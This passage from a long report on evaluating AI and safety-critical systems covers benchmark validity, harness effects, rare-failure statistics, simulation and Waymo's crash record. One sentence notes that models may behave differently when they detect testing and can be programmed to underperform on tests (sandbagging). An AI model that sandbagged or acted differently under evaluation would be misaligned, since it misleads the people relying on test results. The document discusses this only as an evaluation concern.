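| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with rules and examples | 0.773 | 0.707 | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training that stressed critical items | 0.772 | 0.686 | 58.4% |

The choice of score changes the ranking. GPT-5.1 beats DeepSeek-V4-Flash on F1 but loses to it on AR-Geo. AR-Geo appears to be the more valid score, because it correlated more strongly with controllers' acceptability ratings of 200 outputs (0.68, compared with 0.44 for F1).

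The size of the gap between F1 and AR-Geo means less than it seems to, because it depends on $\epsilon$. For a single action, AR-Geo is almost exactly $\epsilon^{1 - \text{AR-Lin}}$, so AR-Geo and AR-Lin always put outputs in the same order, and $\epsilon$ sets how severe the penalty is. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01, the altitude error in the invented example would score 0.16 instead of 0.01. $\epsilon$ therefore works as a tunable severity coefficient, although Chang and colleagues describe the rule as having none. They varied $\epsilon$ and report that the main rankings remained stable.

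The share of instructions with everything right is easier to interpret, although it counts some harmless mistakes as failures. Many outputs were marked wrong because they attached the right heading to a neighbouring phrase. Across four models, adding rules and examples raised the share of exactly recovered headings from 21 to 77 percent. The low scores without examples therefore partly measure unfamiliarity with the marking conventions, an irrelevant influence that a validity check should find.

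Pilots repeat each instruction back so that the controller can catch mistakes, and a second task tested whether models could judge these readbacks. Chang and colleagues wrote 1,000 of them, 700 with errors, and asked models to rate the danger. The results show that two models can perform similarly on one control-tower task and very differently on another. GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus had nearly the same AR-Geo on the first task (0.338 and 0.343), but GPT-4o mini rated the danger too low in 66 percent of the faulty readbacks (459), compared with 7 percent (49) for Qwen-Plus.

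Accuracy was again misleading. Llama-3.1-8B correctly classified 70.6 percent of the readbacks as right or wrong, but labeling every readback wrong would have scored 70 percent. After further training it scored 94.4 percent, but it still underrated the danger in 80 of the 700 faulty readbacks. Chang and colleagues warn against using the task to judge readiness for deployment because they chose the mix of errors instead of sampling live traffic.

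### The software around the model

People always use a language model through other software, which supplies instructions, stores earlier steps and runs tools. Evaluators call this software a harness, and a benchmark score measures the model and harness together.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model on two harnesses, released on the same day in September 2026. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

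| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent are the best from each column, so they also differ in reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to high for both, the gap is 45 points. OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

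Comparisons between models are misleading when the harness also changes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. The first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness.

Both of Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with its maker's own features. An operator needs a third score, measured with the harness it will install. For example, a hospital whose software discards the model's earlier reasoning can't rely on the 99.9 percent score.

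Ordinary chatbots show smaller differences of the same kind. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems on questions from nine benchmarks. They sent each question through both the chatbot's web page and the API, the programming interface that evaluators normally use. Accuracy was on average 3.4 points higher through the API, and 19 points higher for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. On that test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 5 points higher than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 through the API but slightly lower on the web page.

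Adding approximate copies of the chatbots' hidden instructions to the API requests did not close the accuracy gap. The companies don't disclose exactly which version of a model answers on the web page, so some of the gap may come from different models. This limits the conclusions that can be drawn about causes, but a hospital whose staff use the web page has the same problem either way, because the published score doesn't measure the system they use.

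A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Eriksson and colleagues cite evidence that developers can program models to underperform on tests, a practice called sandbagging.

### The case for general capability

Defenders of broad benchmarks can reply that a test does not need to resemble the job. Models that do well on one demanding test tend to do well on others, so a set of varied benchmarks may measure a general capability that helps with almost any task.

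Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Among capability benchmarks, those with different labels, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as strongly as those with the same label. A shared general capability would produce this pattern. The pattern also suggests that a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence of reasoning in particular.

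General capability is a reasonable basis for a shortlist, since a model that does badly on every broad benchmark will probably also do badly at reading controllers' instructions. It is less useful for choosing among the shortlisted models because, as with image benchmarks, a strong correlation across all models is weak evidence about models with similar scores. Desai and colleagues included models with 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and such a wide range makes rankings agree more. In Wang and colleagues' study, the API and web-page rankings had a correlation of 0.96 on a benchmark where scores ranged from about 12 to 63 percent, but only 0.11 on one where they ranged from 92 to 96 percent.

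Correlation also reflects the order of the models, not how often they fail. Even if a general benchmark ranked every model in the air traffic test perfectly, the best result in the table would still have at least one error in 38.6 percent of instructions.

General capability helps least with safety. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks meant to measure the same safety property often ranked models quite differently. Accuracy rankings on BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, so a buyer may mistake a model that reasons better for one that is less biased.

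## How much testing a rare-failure target needs

A few hundred test items are enough to measure an error rate as high as the 38.6 percent in the air traffic test. Safety limits for aircraft and industrial equipment are often millions of times lower. Confirming that a system meets such a limit takes an enormous amount of testing, even when the test data are a random sample of real operation with correct labels, no leakage and no selection error.

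### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on any one trial with probability $p$, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper confidence bound, $p_U$, is the failure rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p_U)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

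By the rule of three, if a system makes no errors in n independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. A runway detector that makes no errors on 1,000 independent images could therefore still fail on up to 0.3 percent of images, or about one in 330. A million images without an error would lower the bound to three in a million. At 600 images per approach, that rate would still mean about one error every 560 approaches. Aviation usually requires a catastrophic failure to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without such a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day about 820 years.

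The 95 percent means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have failed at least once in at least 95 percent of such tests. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95 percent chance of being below the bound.

Goldman and Tsotsos list failure-rate limits from several industries. Some use the International Electrotechnical Commission's safety integrity levels (SILs), which run from 1 to 4, with 4 for the highest risks. Dividing 3 by each limit gives the amount of testing it requires.

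| Target | Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1, continuous operation | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| SIL 4, continuous operation | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million hours (34,000 years) |
| Key aircraft component | 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) |
| SIL 4, occasional use | 1 in 10,000 uses | 30,000 uses |

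The test in the last row is feasible because an emergency shutdown system acts only on demand, so its testing is measured in demands rather than hours. Goldman and Tsotsos contrast limits like these with the error rate of the best ImageNet classifiers, which were wrong about 1 percent of the time even with five guesses per image. At ten images a second, that rate would produce 360 errors an hour, though most would probably be harmless.

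Failures during the test increase the number of trials required. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. If engineers repair the fault instead of continuing the test, they have a new system, and the count of failure-free trials starts again. Repeated attempts also give a bad system more chances to pass. If each of ten repairs leaves the failure rate exactly at the limit, the system has a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of the ten tests that follow.

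A system that meets its target can easily fail the test. If its failure rate is a third of the limit, it has only a 37 percent chance of getting through without a failure, and at a tenth of the limit it has a 74 percent chance. For a 95 percent chance of passing, its failure rate would have to be 1/58 of the limit.

### Frames from one approach

The rule of three assumes independent trials, which frames from one approach are not. Survey statisticians have a formula for the loss of information. If $n$ frames come in groups of $m$, and $\tau$ is the correlation between the errors of two frames in the same group, the frames are worth about

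$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\tau}$$

independent ones. A thousand approaches with 600 frames each produce 600,000 frames. If $\tau$ is 0.1, these are worth about 9,900 independent frames, and if it is 0.5, about 2,000. If every approach either succeeds or fails as a whole, $\tau$ is 1 and the 600,000 frames are worth exactly 1,000.

A test without failures gives no information about $\tau$, because engineers need errors to estimate how errors cluster. The safe choice is to count approaches. A thousand approaches without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.3 percent of approaches. Approaches are also the more useful unit, since a safety limit applies to landings.

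Approaches can also cluster. If crews flew all thousand approaches on 20 days, and the main hazard is a kind of weather that lasts all day, the test has only 20 independent trials. The bound on the failure rate is then about 14 percent of days.

### Two papers from 1993

Butler and Finelli set out this problem for life-critical software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written for NASA's Langley research centre. They argue that software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. The program is fixed, but its inputs are random, so failures occur at random when an input triggers a fault.

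Butler and Finelli give the example of a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. At that limit, its average time to failure is 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and Butler and Finelli note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. A flight control program processes at least ten inputs a second, so the allowed probability of failure per input is about 3 in a million billion.

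They also examined a common shortcut, in which engineers plot how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs and extrapolate the curve. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98 percent to below 0.1 percent over six successive versions of a program. If the trend continued perfectly, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

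Butler and Finelli concede that testing is more practical for slow systems. If a program handles one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. Neither paper gives much reason to think such testing would be practical for a camera that processes ten images a second.

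Littlewood and Strigini also published on this in 1993, using Bayesian statistics, which start from a belief about the failure rate and update it with the test results. Suppose an assessor starts with no preference among failure rates $\lambda$, and the system then runs for $T$ hours without failing. The chance that it survives another $t$ hours is

$$\int_0^\infty T e^{-\lambda T}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda=\frac{T}{T+t}$$

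If $t$ equals $T$, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of doing so for another year. For the chance of failure in the next hour to be as low as one in a billion, the system must already have run for about a billion hours without failing.

These arguments show that a test of feasible length can't distinguish software this reliable from software that is a thousand times worse. Engineers may still be able to build software that meets the target.

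### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the same statistics to driverless cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

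That is the easiest of their three questions, because it assumes a perfect record. The others ask how far the cars must drive to measure their failure rate to within 20 percent, and to show that it is 20 percent lower than the human rate. For the comparison with humans, if $\lambda_0$ is the human rate and $\lambda_1$ the car's true rate, the distance is

$$n=\lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2$$

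where 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 percent and 0.842 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement.

| Question | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, and a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 percent lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

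Settling for a 50 percent chance of detecting the improvement would cut the required distance from 11 billion miles to 5 billion. If the cars were only 5 percent better than human drivers, the required distance would be 215 billion miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model and similar ones rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from an exact formula. It also matters little for the 5 billion miles, because a fleet would have about 43 deaths over that distance. But it matters for very safe cars. If driverless cars had 90 percent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, RAND's bell-curve formula would require only about 70 million miles to show that they were safer. That is too few, because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million.

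Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and will need other methods, including simulation and pilot programmes. They add that some uncertainty will remain even then.

### Adding prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before testing it, for example from design reviews or the record of earlier versions. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge, but the usual methods require engineers to specify how plausible every possible failure rate is. Nobody can justify such a specification in detail, and one chosen for convenience can determine the result.

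Zhao, Strigini and colleagues have developed a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference, and applied it to driverless cars. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most some low value $\varepsilon$. The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that statement gives the least favourable answer.

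In the simplest case the worst curve is easy to find. Let $\theta$ be the prior confidence that the rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and let $\lambda_0$ be the limit, which is higher than $\varepsilon$. A clean test is least likely to support the system if its rate, when good, is exactly $\varepsilon$ and, when bad, is only just above $\lambda_0$. After $T$ hours without failure, the confidence that the system meets the limit is therefore at least

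$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon T}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon T}+(1-\theta)e^{-\lambda_0 T}}$$

With 90 percent prior confidence that the rate is at most a tenth of the limit $\lambda_0$, reaching 95 percent confidence that it is below the limit takes $0.83/\lambda_0$ miles instead of $3/\lambda_0$. For RAND's question about deaths, this cuts the required distance from 275 million miles to 76 million. With 50 percent prior confidence, the required distance is 300 million miles, which is more than the original 275 million, so weak prior evidence does not help under this method.

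For the aircraft limit, the same prior confidence cuts the testing required from 3 billion hours to 830 million, which is still infeasible. A million hours of testing without a failure would raise the assessor's confidence only from 90 percent to 90.01 percent. Nearly all of that confidence would still come from the prior evidence, so the prior evidence needs the closest scrutiny. For a neural network, much of this evidence is likely to be benchmark scores, and a score inflated by leakage or shortcuts would also inflate the prior confidence $\theta$.

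### Two channels that fail together

Redundancy is another way to reach a very low failure rate. If two channels do the same job and the system fails only when both fail, engineers can test each channel to a moderate level and multiply their failure probabilities. Two independent channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours would both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

But suppose the channels share a fraction $\beta$ of their failures. If $p$ is the failure rate of each channel, the system's rate is

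$$p_{\text{sys}}\approx\beta p+\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

With $p$ at 1 in 100,000 and $\beta$ at 1 percent, the first term is 1 in 10 million and the second is about 1 in 10 billion. Sharing 1 percent of their failures therefore makes the system about a thousand times more likely to fail than if the channels failed independently. To keep the system's failure probability below 1 in a billion, the channels could share no more than about 0.009 percent of their failures.

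Testing can't easily establish that $\beta$ is so small. Using the same rates, Butler and Finelli point out that engineers could test for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure (the chance of seeing none is 92 percent). The engineers might then conclude that the channels were independent and claim a failure rate a thousand times too low. Measuring joint failures directly would require the original billions of hours of testing.

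Knight and Leveson also found evidence that separately written programs fail together. They had programmers write 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. Joint failures were much more frequent than if the versions had failed independently. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and neural networks trained on the same images would likely do the same. Using different sensors helps with some causes of joint failure, but fog would block the view of all three cameras in the FAA's hypothetical runway system.

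Multiplication is easier to defend if one channel is so simple that it may have no faults. Suppose engineers are 99 percent sure that a small monitoring program is perfect for its task. The pair can fail only if the program is faulty and the main channel fails, so its failure rate is at most 1 percent of the main channel's, or 1 in 10 million hours. The two numbers can be multiplied because whether the program contains a fault doesn't vary from hour to hour. Engineers could make such a claim for a few lines of code that compare the camera's runway position with satellite navigation, but it is hard to imagine them making it for a neural network.

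### Rare events in simulation

Simulated hours are cheap. If a thousand computers each ran a thousand times faster than real time, they could simulate 3 billion flight hours in about four months. Importance sampling reduces the work much further by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. If $P(x)$ is the probability of a case in the world and $Q(x)$ its probability in the simulation, each failure counts with a weight of $P(x)/Q(x)$:

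$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{failure on }x_i]\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

In an invented example, the runway detector fails only when low sun reflects off a wet runway. This reflection occurs on one approach in 100,000, and the detector fails on 2 percent of those approaches, so its overall failure rate is 2 in 10 million. Ordinary simulation would need about 500 million approaches to produce 100 failures. If half of the simulated approaches have the reflection, 10,000 approaches produce about 100 failures. The reflection is then 50,000 times as common in the simulation as in reality, so each failure is given a weight of 1/50,000, or 0.00002. Adding the weights of 100 failures and dividing by the 10,000 approaches gives the correct rate of 2 in 10 million.

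The saving depends on knowing that the reflection occurs on one approach in 100,000. If it really occurs on one in 10,000, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the mistake. The simulated reflections must also be accurate enough to confuse the detector as real ones do. The estimate leaves out any hazard that nobody has programmed, such as insects on the lens.

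Adaptive stress testing searches for failures in simulation. An algorithm controls the simulated disturbances, such as gusts and sensor errors, and learns which sequences lead to an accident. It looks for the most probable of these sequences by maximising $\sum_t\log P(x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, subject to the system failing. Engineers can then judge whether the sequence is realistic and repair the fault. The search does not produce a failure rate, and it may find nothing even when failures are possible.

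### Where simulated encounters come from

Engineers use all of these methods to test airborne collision avoidance systems. ACAS X, a family of systems developed for the FAA, warns pilots of nearby aircraft and advises them to climb or descend. Real near-collisions are too rare to test it on, so engineers simulate very large numbers of encounters and count how many bring the aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They have also used adaptive stress testing to find encounters in which the aircraft come that close despite the system's advice.

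The encounters come from a statistical model that engineers built from radar recordings of US airspace. The model represents how often aircraft meet at each angle, speed and height, and how they turn or climb as they approach. Engineers use separate models for aircraft under air traffic control and for those flying without it, because a controller often intervenes before two aircraft get close.

Much depends on the model, as an invented example shows. Suppose the system fails to prevent a near-collision in 0.1 percent of encounters when the other aircraft flies steadily, and in 4 percent when that aircraft manoeuvres late.

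| Share of encounters with a late manoeuvre | Encounters ending in a near-collision |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.295% |
| 15% | 0.685% |

With a million simulated encounters, the standard error of the first result is only about 0.005 percentage points. But if late manoeuvres make up 15 percent of encounters in the airspace where the system will fly, the true risk is 2.3 times higher. The choice between the two runway detectors depended on the test mix in the same way. An encounter model from one region or period is therefore evidence about another only if the traffic behaves similarly, which may no longer be true if small drones start to share the airspace.

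### Waymo's 271 million miles

Driverless cars have since provided the kind of evidence that RAND thought would take too long to collect before release. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

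Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, or 55 fewer crashes. These figures imply about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. If the expected number is right, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 85 to 99 percent.

For crashes with any reported injury, the reduction was 82 percent, from about 1,024 to 183. It varied a lot by type of crash.

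| Crash type, any reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes account for nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. The published counts don't separate crashes where the Waymo car hit someone from those where another driver hit it.

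The latest peer-reviewed comparison, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, it found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries. Waymo's later updates report reductions in serious crashes of 92 percent at 170 million miles and 94 percent at 220 million. Each total includes the earlier miles, so these are not separate confirmations, but the reduction has clearly not shrunk with more driving.

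### Which human drivers?

The size of the reduction depends on the human baseline. Expected injury crashes range from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so a national average would be a poor comparison. Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive within each city. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that this adjustment can make a company's results look worse or better. In San Francisco, an early test area had a lower crash rate than the county average, but after the commercial launch the cars drove in areas where the rate was over 30 percent higher than that average.

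Many crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human figures to account for them. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction would fall from 82 percent to 74 percent. Waymo does not correct the figures for serious crashes in this way.

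The baseline also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and a passenger might reasonably expect a robot to match a careful driver. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. But even if they had half as many serious crashes as the average driver, the expected number would fall from 29 to about 15, and Waymo's 3 would still be about 80 percent lower. Newer cars also explain little of the gap. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models.

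Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. The published comparison omits freeways, covers cities with hardly any snow, and can't adjust for the time of day. Waymo also leaves a crash out of the serious category if it can't obtain the police report, although three more such crashes would lower the reduction only to about 90 percent.

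Outsiders can only partly check crash rates, because the US road safety regulator requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes the data behind its calculations, but outsiders still depend on the company for the mileage figures. Scanlon and colleagues, all Waymo employees, say that only one company has published enough data for a rigorous analysis, and they call for independent oversight. The results do not show how safe other companies' cars are.

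### What the record cannot yet show about deaths

In September 2026 Waymo called its data "unequivocal", and it has a strong case on injuries. On its data page, however, Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report deaths separately.

By the rule of three, if a fleet has had no deaths, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is about three deaths over the distance driven. Scanlon and colleagues put the US death rate at 1.20 per 100 million miles in 2024, and at that rate average drivers would have had only about 3.3 deaths over Waymo's distance. The table gives the upper confidence bound for Waymo's death rate, depending on how many of its three serious crashes were fatal.

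| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

Waymo would fall below the national rate only with a perfect record, and even then only slightly. The comparison is also rough because the national figure counts deaths rather than crashes and includes freeways and country roads.

The fall in serious crashes makes fewer deaths likely, as long as the few remaining crashes are not unusually deadly. Waymo also cites a simulation in which researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Because the simulation included only crashes that people had caused, it can't measure how often the software would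 cause a fatal crash that a person would have avoided.

If Waymo's true rate of fatal crashes is 80 percent below the human rate of 1.20 per 100 million miles, a total of about 525 million miles of driving would have an 87 percent chance of showing that it is lower. The company added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would reach 525 million in the autumn of 2027.

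By then, many of those miles will come from older versions of the software and older cars. Waymo combines all its releases in one record, and it has begun testing its sixth-generation system in a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. The combined record is evidence that this car is safe only if there are good reasons to think the new system is at least as safe as the old one.

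## Building a test from the intended operating conditions

Waymo could measure its crash rate because its cars had already driven 271 million miles without a driver. A developer releasing a system for the first time has no such record, so most of the evidence must come from a test. Engineers can build that test from the operational design domain (ODD), the written specification of the conditions in which the system is meant to work.

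| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the ODD | Planned routes, weather and flight records, camera specifications | Measurable parameters with ranges and frequencies | A parameter that matters is missing |
| 2. Set pass marks | Hazard analysis and acceptable risk | A limit for each kind of failure | The limit comes from what the model already scores |
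| 3. Plan the sample | ODD and pass marks | The number of cases for each condition | Rare conditions get too few cases |
| 4. Collect and seal | Sampling plan and recordings of real operation | Labelled data that the developers have not seen | Hard cases drop out |
| 5. Run controls | Finished model and altered test images | Signs of shortcuts or leakage | Evaluators check only for shortcuts they expect |
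| 6. Report by condition | Test results | Failures and an upper bound for each condition | An average hides a bad condition |
| 7. Test the edges | Cases at and outside the limits | The distance from the ODD to the point where performance collapses | Simulated fog differs from real fog |
| 8. Monitor in service | Live images and measurements | A warning when inputs leave the ODD | Missed departures and false alarms |
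| 9. Release in stages | Test results and service records | Wider use or a new test | Someone changes the camera without retesting |

With public data on runway detection, we can follow one example through all nine steps. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) presents an open collection of runway images for camera-based landing, most rendered from Google Earth. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) extends it to 260 of the world's busiest airports and five sources of synthetic images. In the example, a regional airline with 300 landings a day wants to use a runway detector. The flight geometry comes from LARD, but the airline, its limits and its test results are hypothetical.

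### Writing the ODD

LARD 2.0 covers an approach from 6,000 metres to 280 metres before the runway threshold. The aircraft must be within 3 degrees of the centreline, on a path between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees steep. Its nose can point between 15 degrees down and 5 degrees up. It can bank by up to 30 degrees in the first part of the approach but only 10 degrees in the last 2,500 metres. Software can use limits like these to check whether any image is inside the ODD.

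Many projects have nothing so exact. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners who work on critical machine-learning systems, mostly for vehicles. One recalled being told to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked, "What does that mean?" Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow.

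The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates the conditions for the whole system, which it calls the operational domain, from the ODD of the machine-learning component. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, explain that the component's ODD needs finer detail, including how often each value occurs as well as its range. The airline might specify runways at least 30 metres wide, for example, but the detector receives pixels. LARD 2.0 images are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60 degrees, so a runway of width $W$ at distance $D$ is about

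$$\frac{W}{D}\times\frac{512}{\tan 30^\circ}$$

pixels wide near the centre of the image. At 6,000 metres, a 45-metre runway spans about 7 pixels and a 30-metre runway only 4. The component's ODD should therefore include width in pixels, since a detector that works on wide runways at that distance may miss narrow ones.

Matching how often conditions occur is harder than covering their range. LARD 2.0 samples aircraft positions evenly across the permitted ranges, but real aircraft spend most of their time near the middle. Even sampling is good for testing unusual positions, but the raw score it gives doesn't estimate performance in service. According to Bougacha and colleagues, the sampling in the first version of LARD also produced unrealistic landings.

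An ODD can also end up describing whatever data are available. LARD 2.0 leaves out night and bad weather, partly because some of its image sources can't simulate them. This is reasonable for a research benchmark, but the airline lands at night and in rain. It must either test the detector in those conditions or switch it off when they occur.

### From hazards to pass marks

Suppose the airline's safety analysis allows the camera system to cause an accident through unannounced wrong guidance on at most 1 landing in 10 million. For that to happen, three things must go wrong. The detector reports a wrong runway position for more than two seconds, a cross-check against satellite navigation misses the error, and the pilot doesn't notice in time. If the cross-check misses 1 in 1,000 of the detector's errors, and pilots miss 1 in 10 of the errors that get past it, the limit for the detector is

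$$p_{\text{detector}}\le\frac{10^{-7}}{0.001\times 0.1}=10^{-3}$$

or one approach in 1,000. Both fractions refer to approaches on which the detector is already wrong. Engineers can't take them from normal flights, because the fault that misleads the detector may also make the pilot's job harder. They could measure them in a simulator by feeding in false runway positions.

A detector that loses the runway and gives a warning is much less dangerous, so the airline accepts this on 1 approach in 100.

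In EASA's *MLEAP* (2024), a consortium led by an Airbus subsidiary tested evaluation methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and replacing the lookup tables of a drone collision avoidance system with a neural network. The target for damage detection was 95 percent accuracy. The study questions what such a figure means without knowing how the other 5 percent of cases are distributed. It recommends deriving the model's requirements from those of the whole system.

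The airline also has to decide whether its limits apply to the average across all landings or to each condition separately. The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) proposes research benchmarks that divide a task into scenarios and require acceptable risk across a range of possible mixes of them. For failure rates, applying the limit to each condition meets this requirement, because the rate for any mix is a weighted average of the rates for each condition and can't exceed the highest of them.

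### How many approaches each condition needs

By the rule of three, 3,000 independent approaches without a failure would show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The airline has four conditions, so it would need 12,000 approaches without a failure, 3,000 for each condition. A detector with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, would have only a 30 percent chance of completing all 12,000 without a failure.

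In a larger test, with 7,800 approaches in each condition, the upper confidence bound stays below the limit if there are no more than three failures. The same detector would have about a 97 percent chance of passing in all four conditions. The sample is also more than large enough for the second limit, allowing up to 63 announced losses of the runway per condition.

| Condition | Share of landings | Landings per day | Days to record 7,800 |
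|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, sun high or behind | 70% | 210 | 37 |
| Clear day, low sun ahead | 8% | 24 | 325 |
| Clear night | 17% | 51 | 153 |
| Rain or haze | 5% | 15 | 520 |

If the airline recorded every landing until it had 31,200, it would finish in 104 days but have only 1,560 approaches in rain or haze. Even with no failures, those approaches could show only that the failure rate in rain or haze was below about 1.9 in 1,000. The airline needs 520 days to record enough approaches in the rare conditions, or fewer if other airlines carry the camera too. It also needs to spread the recordings over many days and airports, because landings in the same storm aren't independent.

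*Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), guidance written for the US Department of Defense, recommends test sets that are both large and diverse. It also recommends measuring performance on separate subsets, which is useful even when nobody knows how common each condition will be. It doesn't specify how many cases are enough, which depends on the pass mark.

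### Why no test covers every combination

Four conditions describe a landing only coarsely. A fuller ODD might have ten parameters, such as sun angle, visibility, runway width and surface, each divided into five levels. That makes $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, combinations. At 300 landings a day, testing each combination once would take 89 years, even if no landing repeated a combination.

Pairwise coverage is a more modest goal, in which every level of each parameter appears at least once with every level of every other parameter. The number of such pairs is

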